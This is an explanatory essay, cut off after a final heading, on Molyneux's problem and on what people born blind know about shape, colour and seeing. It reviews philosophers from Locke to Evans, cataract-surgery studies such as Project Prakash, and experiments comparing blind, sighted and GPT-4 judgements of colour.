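William Molyneux was an Irish scientist who wrote on optics and whose wife had gone blind in the first year of their marriage. He sent Locke a problem in 1688 and got no reply. He tried again in 1693, and Locke printed the problem in the second edition of his *Essay* the following year. The problem is whether a man born blind, who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which is which before touching them if he were given sight.

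Molyneux thought that a man born blind who gained his sight could not tell a globe from a cube by looking, because he would not yet have learned that what affects his touch in one way must affect his sight in another. Locke agreed, which is surprising because he held that we get the idea of shape from both senses, and a person who already has the idea should be able to apply it. One explanation is that he thought sight directly supplies only flat shape. He thought that a globe gives the eye a flat circle with varied shading, which the mind has learned from experience to judge as a ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* describes a continuing dispute over this reading. Locke also hedged his answer, saying that the man could not tell which was which "with certainty" and "at first sight".

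George Berkeley gave a more radical "no" in 1709. He held that the shapes we see and the shapes we feel are different kinds of thing that share the same names. We learn which of them go together much as we learn which words go with which things, and a visible square would not suggest a felt one to someone who had not learned the connection. On his view, a person born blind has no idea of visible shape, just as they have no idea of colour.

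Leibniz answered "yes", provided the man knows that one object is the cube and the other the sphere, and has time to think. A cube has eight corners and a sphere has none, so anyone who knows this by touch can look for the object with corners. Leibniz supported this by arguing that a blind person and a paralysed person who has never felt shapes can learn the same geometry, although they have no sensory images in common. They must therefore share something other than images.

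Denis Diderot wrote in 1749 that the answer depended partly on who the man was. He thought that the eye could learn to see without help from touch, but would need time. After that, an uneducated person might see two different figures without knowing what to call them, whereas a mathematician could reason out which was the square and which the circle.

These philosophers were not all answering the same question, since Leibniz allowed the man to reason and Locke did not, at least at first sight. In *Many Molyneux Questions*, the philosophers Mohan Matthen and Jonathan Cohen argue that the answer may also differ between spatial features. Someone might recognise straight edges at once but need weeks to recognise solid bodies.

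### One space for the body to act in

In an essay published in 1985, after his death, the philosopher Gareth Evans recast the problem as a debate between two people, V and B. V holds that anyone who can apply the concept "square" by touch can also apply it by sight without further learning, because they have the same reason to apply it in both cases. B, whose view resembles Berkeley's, holds that someone could perceive squares perfectly well through both senses and still learn something new on discovering that the shape they felt was the shape they saw.

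Evans sided with V. He argued that when someone feels an object or hears a sound, they perceive it in an egocentric position, meaning one relative to their own body, such as left or right, above or below, near or far. Perceiving something as on the left is largely a matter of being ready to turn, reach or point that way. Sight guides the same movements, so it must place things in the same egocentric space. Four corners arranged in a square therefore have the same arrangement for the hand and the eye, and a person who has the concept of a square has all they need to apply it to what they see. Matthen and Cohen (2024), in *Molyneux's question about perceptual knowledge*, credit Evans with showing that the main issue is not whether the link between the senses is innate.

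Noë reaches a similar answer from his sensorimotor theory. Feeling a cube and looking at one involve different movements, but the hand and the eyes have to move from corner to corner in the same pattern.

Some of the evidence from people born blind makes Evans's first step less secure. When sighted people cross their hands and someone taps each hand in quick succession, they often name the wrong hand as the one tapped first. Their right hand is on the left side of space, so the two ways of describing its position conflict. People born blind don't make this mistake. Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, studied people whose cataracts were present at birth or developed in childhood, and conclude that a person needs sight early in life for the automatic link between touch and outside space to develop. Without that link, a tap on a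 crossed right hand seems to be primarily a tap on the right hand, not a tap on the left side of space. This suggests that touch and sight share one space less automatically than Evans's argument requires. It doesn't refute him, since people born blind can still work out where their hand is and reach accurately with it.

Evans also saw that an operation on the eyes would be a poor test, because eyes work badly after surgery. He instead imagined stimulating the visual cortex of a person born blind to produce phosphenes arranged in a square or a circle. Gallagher (2024), in *Molyneux and motor plasticity*, compares this with an artificial vision system that William Dobelle described in 2000, which sent signals from a camera directly to electrodes on the cortex. One user who went blind at 36 had some success. Another, aged 62 and blind since the age of five, saw no phosphenes. If someone born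 blind also saw none, Evans's test could not be carried out.

John Campbell turned the question into a test of a theory he calls radical externalism, which holds that the character of an experience of shape depends entirely on the shape perceived. An object has the same shape whether one looks at it or handles it, so on this theory the two experiences must have the same character. Nothing in them would then give the person a reason to doubt that they were perceiving one property, and V would be right. A newly sighted person who could see and feel squares clearly, and still reasonably doubt that they were the same shape, would refute the theory.

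Green finds gaps in this argument. Externalism about experience could be true without the perceiver knowing it, so the perceiver might still wonder whether two experiences with the same character present the same shape. Green's main objection is that perceiving a shape involves perceiving simpler features that compose it. A square, for example, can be perceived as four equal sides with right angles between them or as a figure with certain axes of symmetry. Two senses could therefore present the same square through different features, and the experiences could differ even though the square has all of those features.

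### Patients from 1728 to 1963

The first published evidence came from the English surgeon William Cheselden in 1728. He had removed cataracts from a boy of 13, who at first could not tell one thing from another by sight, however different their shapes. The boy thought everything he saw touched his eyes, as what he felt touched his skin. Berkeley thought the report confirmed his theory.

The report is weaker evidence than Berkeley thought, because its title, as the Royal Society lists it, describes the patient as someone who was "born blind, or lost his Sight so early" that he could not remember seeing.

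Cheselden therefore could not rule out some early sight. He tested the boy in ordinary surroundings rather than with a cube and a sphere. La Mettrie and Diderot suspected that the boy's eyes had not recovered from the operation, or that Cheselden had asked him leading questions. Researchers have since identified the boy as Daniel Dolins. According to The Ophthalmologist, Daniel's father had trained as a philosopher and knew Berkeley well enough to sit on a committee for him. Daniel may have heard about the theory that his answers seemed to confirm, though this doesn't show that anyone coached him.

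Later surgeons did use solid shapes. In 1841, a doctor named Franz showed a sphere and a cube to a teenage patient several days after an operation. The patient called them a disc and a "quadrangular figure", as Locke would have expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia also includes a 30-year-old man whose surgeon, Ramsay, described his case in 1903. A day after first identifying a face, the man told a ball from a brick while moving his fingers, "trying to feel them in imagination". He may have done so by imagining how each would feel rather than by recognising a shape common to sight and touch.

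The best-known patient of the twentieth century is S.B., whom Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace described in *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963). He lost his sight when he was very young and regained it at 52. Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia, in *Molyneux's Question and the Semantics of Seeing*, retell how he named almost every object in his hospital room and told the time from a wall clock, as he had done for years by feeling the hands of a watch without a glass. He could also read capital letters, which he had learned by touch. At the Science Museum, however, he could not recognise a lathe in a glass case, although he knew such machines well by touch. After running his hands over it, he said, "Now that I felt it I can see."

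The letters and the clock suggest that what S.B. had learned by touch transferred to sight. But he had seen for some months or more in infancy, and Gregory and Wallace first examined him 48 days after the first of his two operations, so he had already had weeks to look at things and touch them. He is therefore a poor test of what happens at first sight, though his case shows that knowledge gained by touch can help someone who is learning to see.

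### Five patients in India

Doctors in rich countries now find and treat most curable blindness in infancy, so suitable patients are rare there. Pawan Sinha of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up Project Prakash in India, where many children with curable blindness go untreated. In 2011, Sinha, Richard Held and their colleagues reported on five of its patients, four boys and a girl aged 8 to 17. Four had dense cataracts from birth and one had clouded corneas. Before treatment, all could tell light from dark, and two could tell where a bright light came from, but none could make out shapes.

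The researchers tested each patient within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, using 20 pairs of objects like large toy bricks. The patient felt or saw one object, then was presented with it again alongside a different one and had to say which was the original. Patients were right in 98 percent of trials when they felt the objects both times, and in 92 percent when they saw them both times. When they felt the original and had to find it by sight, they were right in 58 percent, not reliably better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

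The researchers tested three of the patients again with new objects, and all three now matched felt shapes to seen ones well above chance, at over 80 percent on average. The patients had received no training in between. One had the second test after five days, another after a week and the third after nearly five months, though accounts of the study often say that the improvement took five days. Held's team concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably "no", but that the brain may already contain the machinery for linking the two senses, since the link formed so quickly.

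A single case from China suggests that the link between touch and sight can form even faster. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, filmed a Tibetan girl after surgeons removed dense cataracts from both her eyes. Within 24 minutes she was reaching for objects accurately. About 32 hours after first seeing, she could recognise by sight an object she had looked at while holding it. On the third day, she recognised by sight an object she had only held.

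The girl progressed in a different order from Held's patients. On the second day she failed even to recognise by touch objects she had already felt, which she should have been able to do all her life. Her early failures may therefore have had more to do with the task than with the link between her senses. As soon as she could match objects within each sense, she could also match them from touch to sight. But by then she had spent two days looking at what she was handling, so her success doesn't show that she could do this without experience.

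Sight and touch can also combine fully in the long run. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, because perceived size affects felt weight. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals with a history of congenital visual deprivation* (2021) found the usual illusion in people tested at least a year after surgery for cataracts they were born with.

### Had the patients seen the shapes?

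Molyneux's question is about someone who can see the cube and the sphere, but Schwenkler argues in *Do things look the way they feel?* that Held's patients probably could not see the bricks as solid shapes. In the task that used sight alone, the object looked the same both times because patients saw it from the same angle. They could have matched it by its shading, colours or rough outline without seeing its solid shape. Those clues would not have helped them compare it with something they had felt.

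Schwenkler's main evidence comes from the same research group. Two weeks to three months after surgery, three patients looked at pictures of cubes and pyramids with differently shaded faces and reported each face as a separate object. In photographs of everyday things, they pointed to each patch of colour or brightness as if it were a separate object.

Schwenkler proposed repeating the experiment with moving objects, or with patients who could walk around them. The idea came partly from M.M., who lost his sight at three and regained it at 43. Five months after his operation, he described a line drawing of a cube as "a square with lines", but when the drawing moved as a rotating solid would, he immediately saw a cube. However, M.M. may have learned to see depth in movement before he lost his sight. In a blog post, *Every experience of the visible has always been given to me*, Schwenkler grants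 that newly sighted people may have to learn this too. If they can learn it only by looking at things while handling them, no one could run the experiment that Molyneux imagined.

Held's team doubted that their patients improved because they had begun to see in three dimensions, since patients take months to learn to see whole objects and the improvement took days. They suggested that the patients used simple features that sight and touch both supply, such as corners, edges and curves. This is a problem for Schwenkler. If corners and edges were enough to match the objects a week later, and the patients could already see corners and edges on the second day, then their early failure seems to be a failure to connect the senses rather than a failure to see.

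Schwenkler could reply by using Green's account of edges. A line in the visual image may be the edge of an object, the edge of a shadow or a mark on a surface, and only the edge of an object can be felt. The patients who took each shaded patch for a separate object evidently could not tell these apart. They might have seen all the lines on the second day without knowing which were the brick's edges. If they learned to tell after a week's experience, they would have improved at seeing, not at connecting sight with touch.

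Brogaard and colleagues distinguish two senses of "see": one is purely visual, and the other depends on background knowledge, such as knowing what a cube looks like from one corner. A patient might see the brick in the first sense but not the second. Two years after his operation, M.M. said he had become better at guessing what he was looking at, but was still guessing.

Gallagher thinks it is hard to deny that the patients saw the shapes in some sense, since they could match them by sight. He accepts that the answer for real patients is "no", and attributes this to the deterioration of the visual cortex during years without sight. He thinks a person whose visual cortex had not deteriorated, and whose senses were connected from birth as he believes babies' are, would answer correctly. Nobody seems to have published a test that would decide between these explanations. Green suggests using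 figures that computer scientists use to test image-recognition systems, such as a square whose sides consist of small curves. A patient who groups it with squares is seeing the whole shape, while one who groups it with circles is relying on the parts.

S.B. was less susceptible than other people to illusions of depth. But *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* cites a study of Project Prakash children who experienced certain visual illusions immediately after surgery. If those illusions depend on how the visual system handles depth, some depth processing may work without practice.

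### Babies and chicks

Newborn babies have had almost no chance to learn, and their visual systems have not deteriorated. In 1979, Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton let babies about a month old suck either a smooth dummy or a knobbly one without seeing it. The babies then looked longer at the one they had felt. Other researchers have found the result hard to repeat, and a month-old baby has already had weeks of seeing and touching. Arlette Streri and her colleagues later reported that babies hours or days old could recognise by sight a shape they had held in their right hand.

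Experiments on chicks allow stricter control, because the animals need no surgery and have no damaged visual cortex or earlier sight. In 2024, Elisabetta Versace and colleagues hatched chicks in complete darkness and kept them there with either smooth or bumpy objects. When the chicks first saw light, those that had lived with smooth objects approached smooth ones much more often than the other chicks did, so the transfer from touch to sight was immediate.

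The results show that a brain can connect touch with sight before any experience of both. They don't settle the dispute between V and B, because a built-in connection could be a mere association. Schwenkler notes that in infants the link might work below the level of experience, with nothing in how a thing looks to suggest how it feels. Evans made the same point about Molyneux's man. If the sight of a square brought a feeling of squareness to mind, he could name it correctly and still reasonably wonder whether the two were the same property. The man who moved his fingers while looking at the ball and the brick may have been in a similar position.

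### What a "no" would mean

Evans thought that failure would be more decisive than success, because a person who really saw the square, thought about it and still could not say what it was would refute V. Green argues that such a case would show that it is possible to see and feel the same shape without being able to tell that it is the same, but not that this is true of people who have always seen, because the newly sighted may represent shapes differently in both senses.

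Evidence from sighted people supports this. They recognise an object better within one sense if it has the same orientation as before, but turning it through 180 degrees makes no difference when they move between touch and sight. They seem to match what they feel with what they see using a representation of the whole shape that doesn't depend on the angle. Newly sighted people may be unable to form this representation by sight. In one study, 11 people who had gained sight could find the odd one out in a display by its colour, size or flat shape, but did no better than chance when it differed in solid shape. M.M. still could not match solid shapes seen from different angles more than a decade after his operation.

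The extent of the damage may depend on how long the blindness lasted. UCLouvain's *Learning to see after being born blind* (2025) reports on people who were blind for several months as babies, until surgeons removed their cataracts. Their brains' processing of visual detail was permanently altered, but their processing of faces and objects was largely intact. Held's patients had been blind for 8 to 17 years, and those years, rather than the lack of sight at birth, may have left them unable to see solid shapes.

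If someone born blind gained sight and could not match the shapes they saw to the shapes they knew by touch, that would not show that touch and sight represent different things. Someone who learned the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales separately could measure the same fever on both without knowing that 39°C is about 102°F. Touch and sight might likewise represent the same squareness in two forms that a person has to learn to convert. A failure to match would be evidence about the forms. It would support the view that someone born blind lacks a kind of spatial content that sighted people have, but only if the forms turned out to have nothing in common, as Berkeley believed.

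People born blind certainly cannot perceive shapes at a great distance. Touch reaches only as far as an arm or a stick, and hearing locates things that make or reflect sound, but neither gives the shape of a cloud, a distant hill or the moon. Three days after his operation, S.B. saw a crescent moon through the hospital window and took it for a reflection in the glass. When a nurse told him what it was, he was surprised, because he had expected a quarter moon to look like a quarter of a cake. He knew both shapes by touch and was mistaken only about which one people meant by "quarter moon".

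## What do people born blind know about colour and sight?

People born blind can learn shapes by touch, but they can learn about colour only from other people's words and their own reasoning. Locke told his story of scarlet and the trumpet to show how little anyone could learn this way. In the 1930s, educational psychologists such as Thomas Cutsforth called blind people's visual words "verbalisms" because they thought the words meant nothing to the people using them.

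### Looking with the hands

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, tested this view by following three children, all born blind, from the age of 18 months to five years. After a mild delay, the children's speech developed normally, and at about two and a half they were saying "look" and "see" as often as sighted children do. To find out what the words meant to a blind child, Landau and Gleitman gave instructions to a blind three-year-old and to four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

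When the researchers told the children to look at a table, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When told to touch it, she only tapped or banged it. Told to touch it but not look at it, she banged it, and when told that she could now look, she explored all its surfaces. Even when asked to look with their hands, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards the table and moved their hands pointlessly, for example by putting their palms together. Landau and Gleitman concluded that all five children understood "look" to mean exploring something with the sense they mainly relied on.

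The girl's word "look" seems to have meant more than careful feeling, because she did not treat her mother's looking as feeling. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round when asked to let her mother see the back of her trousers, and put her own body in the way when asked to stop her mother seeing something. So by the age of three she knew that sight works at a distance and in a particular direction, and that solid things block it.

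To find out how she could have learned this, Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video of the girl with her mother. They first guessed that the mother said "look" and "see" when an object was within the girl's reach. She did, but she used nearly all her common verbs in that situation, so nearness alone could not distinguish "look" from "play" or "put". Sentence patterns helped because "see" can be followed by an "if" clause, as in the mother's "Let's see if Granny's home", and "put" cannot. Together, the sentence patterns and the nearness of objects were enough to tell each of the mother's common verbs from the others. The analysis shows that this information was available to the girl, but not that she used it.

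A 1985 book by the same researchers extended the work to colour words. At four, a blind girl, Kelli, understood that physical things can have colours but mental ones cannot, and that people perceive colour only with their eyes. She also knew the colours of some familiar things, including her golden dog, white milk and green grass.

Blind adults know that staring is intense and prolonged while peeking is brief, and that a flash is bright and may repeat while a glow is faint and steady. When Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar such words are in meaning, the two groups' judgements of words like "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle" correlated at 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 20 adults born blind and 40 sighted adults how likely an observer would be to notice features such as a person's hat or eye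 colour. A formula based on distance, looking time and the size of the feature closely predicted their ratings.

Cutsforth's claim is therefore wrong for words about seeing. But much of what these people know about sight concerns distance, direction, time and obstacles, which they also know about from their other senses. Colour is a harder test because it has fewer parallels in the other senses.

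### Arranging the colours

Sighted people judge orange to be more like red than like green, and violet to be fairly close to both blue and red. Researchers can map such judgements using multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places items so that the distances between them match the judged differences as closely as possible. In the map for sighted people, the colours fall roughly on a circle in the order of the spectrum, with violet next to red.

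In the 1970s, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked six adults blind from birth and 14 sighted adults to compare all 36 pairs of nine colour names. When mapped, the sighted group's comparisons formed the colour circle. The blind group's map showed almost no trace of it, and the names fell into two clusters, warm colours (red, orange, yellow and gold) and cool ones.

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, used the same nine names with three groups of 16 college students. One group had been totally blind since before six months of age, another had lost their sight at around 15, and the third was sighted. Marmor told them to treat two colours as similar if one blends into the other, as white blends through grey into black. The students then ranked the 36 pairs from most to least alike. This time all three groups produced the circle,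 and the early blind group differed from the usual order only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Marmor's circle for the early blind is an average across people who differed widely. The map accounted for 79 percent of the variation in sighted people's rankings but only 44 percent for the early blind. It accounted for more than half of the variation in an individual's rankings for all 16 sighted students and 15 of the late blind, but for only seven of the early blind. A group of six could therefore easily include few people who know the circle well. Marmor's early blind students may also have been unusually well informed. They were at college, and in every group those who scored higher on a verbal intelligence test fitted the map better.

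The students had not simply recited the colours of the rainbow. Ten of the early blind said they had neither used nor thought of the spectrum, and the five who had used it did not produce a better circle than the others. The students mentioned learning about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress to please sighted people.

Shepard and Cooper later published a larger comparison, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992). People with red-green colour-blindness produced the full colour circle when they judged colour names, but when they judged the colours themselves it collapsed along the line from red to green, so they knew from language about differences they could not see. Even a person who sees no colours came close to the normal pattern using names. The totally blind participants all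 fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind. Language can evidently supply most of the circle, but the blind participants had not learned as much of it as people with some sight had.

People born blind may find it more natural to divide colours into warm and cool than to arrange them in a circle. In 2018, Armin Saysani and colleagues collected numerical ratings of colour similarity and found that the resulting maps were similar for adults born blind and adults who had lost their sight later. Both groups seemed to organise colours by a metaphor of temperature, which would also explain Shepard and Cooper's two clusters. In a 2021 study by the same researchers, blind and sighted people made similar judgements when placing colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast.

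Some links between colour and other qualities are weaker without sight. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018), early blind people judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people matched tones of different pitch to colour names. People born blind chose much the same tones as people with normal colour vision, except that they did not distinguish red from green.

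These studies concern relations among colours, but Marmor points out that knowing a colour word also includes knowing which things it applies to. Marmor expected that if a person born blind miraculously gained sight, they would not be able to point out which thing was red, however well they knew that red lies next to orange.

### Elephants, sharks and parrots

Researchers have also asked what people born blind know about how particular things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants read animal names in Braille or print, put the animals in order of size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

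On average, the blind and sighted groups ordered the animals almost identically. For example, 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones ranked elephants as larger than rhinos. But individual rankings agreed less well. Blind participants' size rankings matched those of a separate sighted sample 50 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for sighted participants. For height, the figures were 30 and 62 percent. Blind participants knew that elephants and giraffes are taller than lions, but only sighted participants consistently ranked giraffes as taller than elephants.

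The sorting task let Kim and colleagues test how blind people learn these things. If they mainly remember descriptions that sighted people give them, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. To measure this ease, the researchers asked the sighted participants to label their piles and calculated the chance that two labels for the same animal would match. If *n* people use a given word and there are *N* labels in all, the chance is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all the different words, divided by *N*(*N* − 1). It is 1 if everyone uses the same word and 0 if no two people do. Ten answers of "yellow" and ten of "green" would give 180/380, or about 0.47.

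| Feature sorted | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about the animals' colour, even though colour was the easiest feature to describe. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people relied on remembered descriptions. Sighted people made consistent piles, such as white for the polar bear, sheep and swan, or pink for the pig and flamingo. The blind participants' sorting showed no such piles, and none of their colour sorts could be mistaken for a sighted person's.

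Kim and colleagues propose that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture, which are closely tied to an animal's kind, but badly for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

Blind participants' mistakes are consistent with inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them thought that hippos have fur, and 30 percent thought that elephants do, as one might expect of mammals, while almost every sighted participant said that both have bare skin. Asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot, which lacks a long neck and long legs, while 63 percent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is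 not a bird. Inference worked better than sight in one case, as blind participants were more likely to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

Locke's view that words can convey shapes but not colours to a blind person would explain the gap between shape and colour differently. Kim and colleagues say that their results cannot fully rule this out, but they argue that colour cannot be entirely inaccessible to blind people, who learn a good deal about it. A weaker form of Locke's explanation could still be true, in which colour words are harder to remember because they connect with nothing the person has felt.

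### Yellow bananas and invented gems

Two years later, Judy Kim and colleagues asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people to name the colours of 54 objects. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, whereas almost all the sighted ones did. Bananas are green before they ripen, so an answer other than yellow doesn't necessarily show ignorance, but the blind group agreed less on colours than the sighted group across all kinds of object.

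The researchers then asked participants how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour. Part of this test used invented objects. Participants imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with its own objects and its own names for them, such as a green gem called an "Enly" that the islanders used for power.

Suppose a participant born blind hears about an invented green gem called the Enly and has to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely the next one is to be green. They cannot remember the answer, because the gem doesn't exist. But they can reason that natural things get their colour from what they are made of or how they form, and that another gem of the same kind will have formed in the same way, so the next one is probably green. If the object is a household gadget whose colour doesn't affect its use, they can reason that its maker chose the colour and might have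 made others in red or blue, so the rating should be lower. A made object whose colour matters to its use, such as a stop sign, should get a high rating, because its makers have a reason to keep to one colour.

Both groups gave ratings of this kind, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them for the invented objects. To check whether participants were following a cruder rule, that natural things are alike in every way and manufactured things are not, the researchers also asked how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object. Both groups gave higher ratings to manufactured things on this question, so they were not applying one rule to every question. The pattern was the same for real objects, although the difference between natural and manufactured things was somewhat smaller in the blind group.

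Blind and sighted people also gave similar explanations for why things have the colours they do. For natural things, about a third of each group said they just are that colour, and about as many mentioned a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility.

Bedny, the senior researcher, disagreed with Locke in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Bedny thinks that conversation conveys a deeper understanding of colour better than it conveys isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow. Locke's followers expect blind people to pick up such facts without the deeper understanding.

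The experiment supports this for one kind of understanding, since it shows that people born blind know how things come to have their colours, who controls those colours and what purposes they serve. But most of the reasoning about the gem would still work if "green" were replaced by "rough" or "magnetic". The task doesn't require knowing anything specific to green, such as its place between yellow and blue. The similarity studies are better evidence of that kind of knowledge, and their results are more mixed.

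Nobody has yet traced when blind people learn what they know about colour. According to Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021), the research team suspects that blind people learn it from conversation and reading. Sighted children might start earlier, before they can talk, and blind children might catch up once they have language.

### Word patterns or reasoning

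Everyone in this debate agrees that blind people's knowledge of colour comes mainly from language, but they disagree about how people extract it. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argue that Kim's team underestimated the role of patterns in which words occur together. They used computer models that learn by predicting which words will appear near a given word. These models represent each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar surroundings. The researchers could therefore test, for example, whether the list for "shark" is more similar to the list for "skin" or the list for "feathers".

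These models had no built-in reasoning about kinds, but the similarities they produced between animals correlated with how people sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. Like blind people, the models captured much less about colour than about shape. They also contained information about which animals belong to the same family. Lewis and colleagues point out that Kim's explanation depends on such information. If blind people infer that an animal has feathers because it is a bird, they must first have learned that it is a bird, which they could have done from word patterns.

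Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al*, accept that blind people may well learn the families of animals through language, but object that people use this knowledge in a way the models do not. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the model, which made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

Another exchange concerned colour alone. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that in film subtitles "elephant" appears more often with "white", "pink" or "blue" than with "grey". Speakers seldom mention a colour that everyone takes for granted, but they do mention exceptions, brand names and cartoon characters such as the Pink Panther. Ostarek's team suggested that blind people may be memorising what they hear, and that what they hear is misleading. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answer in *Reply to Ostarek et al* that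 blind participants still gave an animal's usual colour more often than an unusual one. The participants must be doing more than counting how often words occur together, perhaps working out that nobody would bother to say "white crow" if crows were usually white.

Simple counting does seem to be ruled out, but the more general proposal about word patterns is not. In 2021, Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues found that models of the kind Lewis used also capture the links between colours and adjectives that blind and sighted people share, such as red with hot and blue with cold. The feathered goldfish is evidence against one fairly simple model, and a better model might not make that mistake. Blind people's own mistakes don't settle the question either, because a model that had learned how animals are grouped into families could also predict that a hippo is furry.

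The evidence that blind people infer colour is firmer where they can give their reasons. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025), 19 people with at most minimal light perception since birth estimated how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. Half the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy tale book or fruit sweets, and each was paired with a plainer object of similar shape, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers. Blind and sighted people both gave higher estimates for the objects that benefit from colour, by the same margin. Their estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how much having many colours would help each object do its job.

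When asked why a fairy tale book is colourful, a sighted participant mentioned books at home, while a blind one said that such books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". An explanation given afterwards may not describe how the person reached the answer, but Hauptman and colleagues collected the estimates before participants knew they would have to explain them. Within the pairs, blind people agreed with sighted people less than two sighted groups agreed with each other, which suggests that sighted people also drew on memories of real books and sweets.

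### A model that has only read

Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to see how much of this knowledge language contains. Earlier work had found that models trained only on text can report the colours of common objects and place red closer to orange than to green. GPT-4 also assigned more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 on average with those of individual blind and sighted people, less than the human groups did with each other. On the differences within pairs, it correlated with the blind group at 0.6, but not reliably with the sighted group. That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may match people more closely. The model's answers also contain the kind of visual talk that Cutsforth complained about, since its explanation for the manual refers to "most I've seen".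 The comparison shows that text alone carries a lot of information about colour, so people born blind could get it from there. But blind people also have sensations to connect with what they learn, which a text-only model lacks. They have peeled bananas and felt the sun and a hot stove, so when they learn that red is a hot colour, they connect a quality they have never seen with one they know well.

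### Knowledge that doesn't come to mind

People may know an object's colour without using it when they think about the object. In a 2007 study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, all but a few blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables. When participants judged which of these foods were alike, colour influenced the sighted group's judgements but not the blind group's, even among blind people who had named the colours correctly. Sighted people think of yellow when they think of a banana, whereas these blind participants seem to have known the colour as a fact they could recall when asked.

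In *Non-visual colour*, a 2025 qualitative study, totally blind people also had detailed knowledge of colours, as well as opinions and favourites. Colour mattered to them because it let them take part in the sighted world and talk with sighted friends. It was more abstract for those who had never seen it, and the researchers suggest this may be why it was not very important in their private lives.

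Blind people's concepts may also draw more on touch than sighted people's do. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) gave 100 nouns to 17 early blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how much people experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. Six of the blind participants could tell light from dark. The two groups rated sight about equally, at 4.09 for blind participants and 4.36 for sighted ones. Blind participants rated touch higher, at 3.35 against 2.74, and did so for every type of object except animals.

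The question asked how "people" experience these things, so the ratings for sight show that blind participants know how things appear to the sighted. They show little about how blind participants think of these things for themselves. Speed and colleagues chose this wording because they expected blind participants to answer 0 for sight if asked about their own experience. The difference in touch is more revealing, because the wording gave blind participants no reason to raise those ratings. They may have been answering partly from their own experience.

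*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) reports an attempt to measure what verbs such as "see" mean to blind people by testing their memory instead of asking their opinion. In earlier work, sighted people remembered phrases such as "to take a cup" less well if they learned them with their hands behind their back, presumably because the posture interfered with imagining the action. If "see" means something like exploring by hand to a blind person, as "look" did to the blind three-year-old studied by Landau and Gleitman, the posture should also impair blind people's memory for phrases such as "to see a guitar".

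Researchers tested 25 sighted people and 25 early blind people, 19 of whom were blind from birth and none of whom had visual memories. Everyone heard lists of phrases about handling, seeing or doing something else with an object, such as hearing it. After comparing tones for a minute, they heard each verb and had to recall its object. With their hands behind their backs, both groups remembered fewer of the objects learned with handling verbs. For seeing verbs, posture made no reliable difference to the sighted group, but the blind group remembered more with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

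Dutriaux and Bottini take the result as evidence that bodily experience shapes knowledge. The posture affected only blind people's memory for seeing, which does suggest that the verb is connected with hands for them. But the theory predicted interference, so the experiment can't count as strong support for it until the improvement is explained. Researchers in this field also use very different tasks. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), which compares the gestures and speech of blind and sighted people, notes that this variety makes it hard to say how far visual experience matters.

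### Where the brain keeps it

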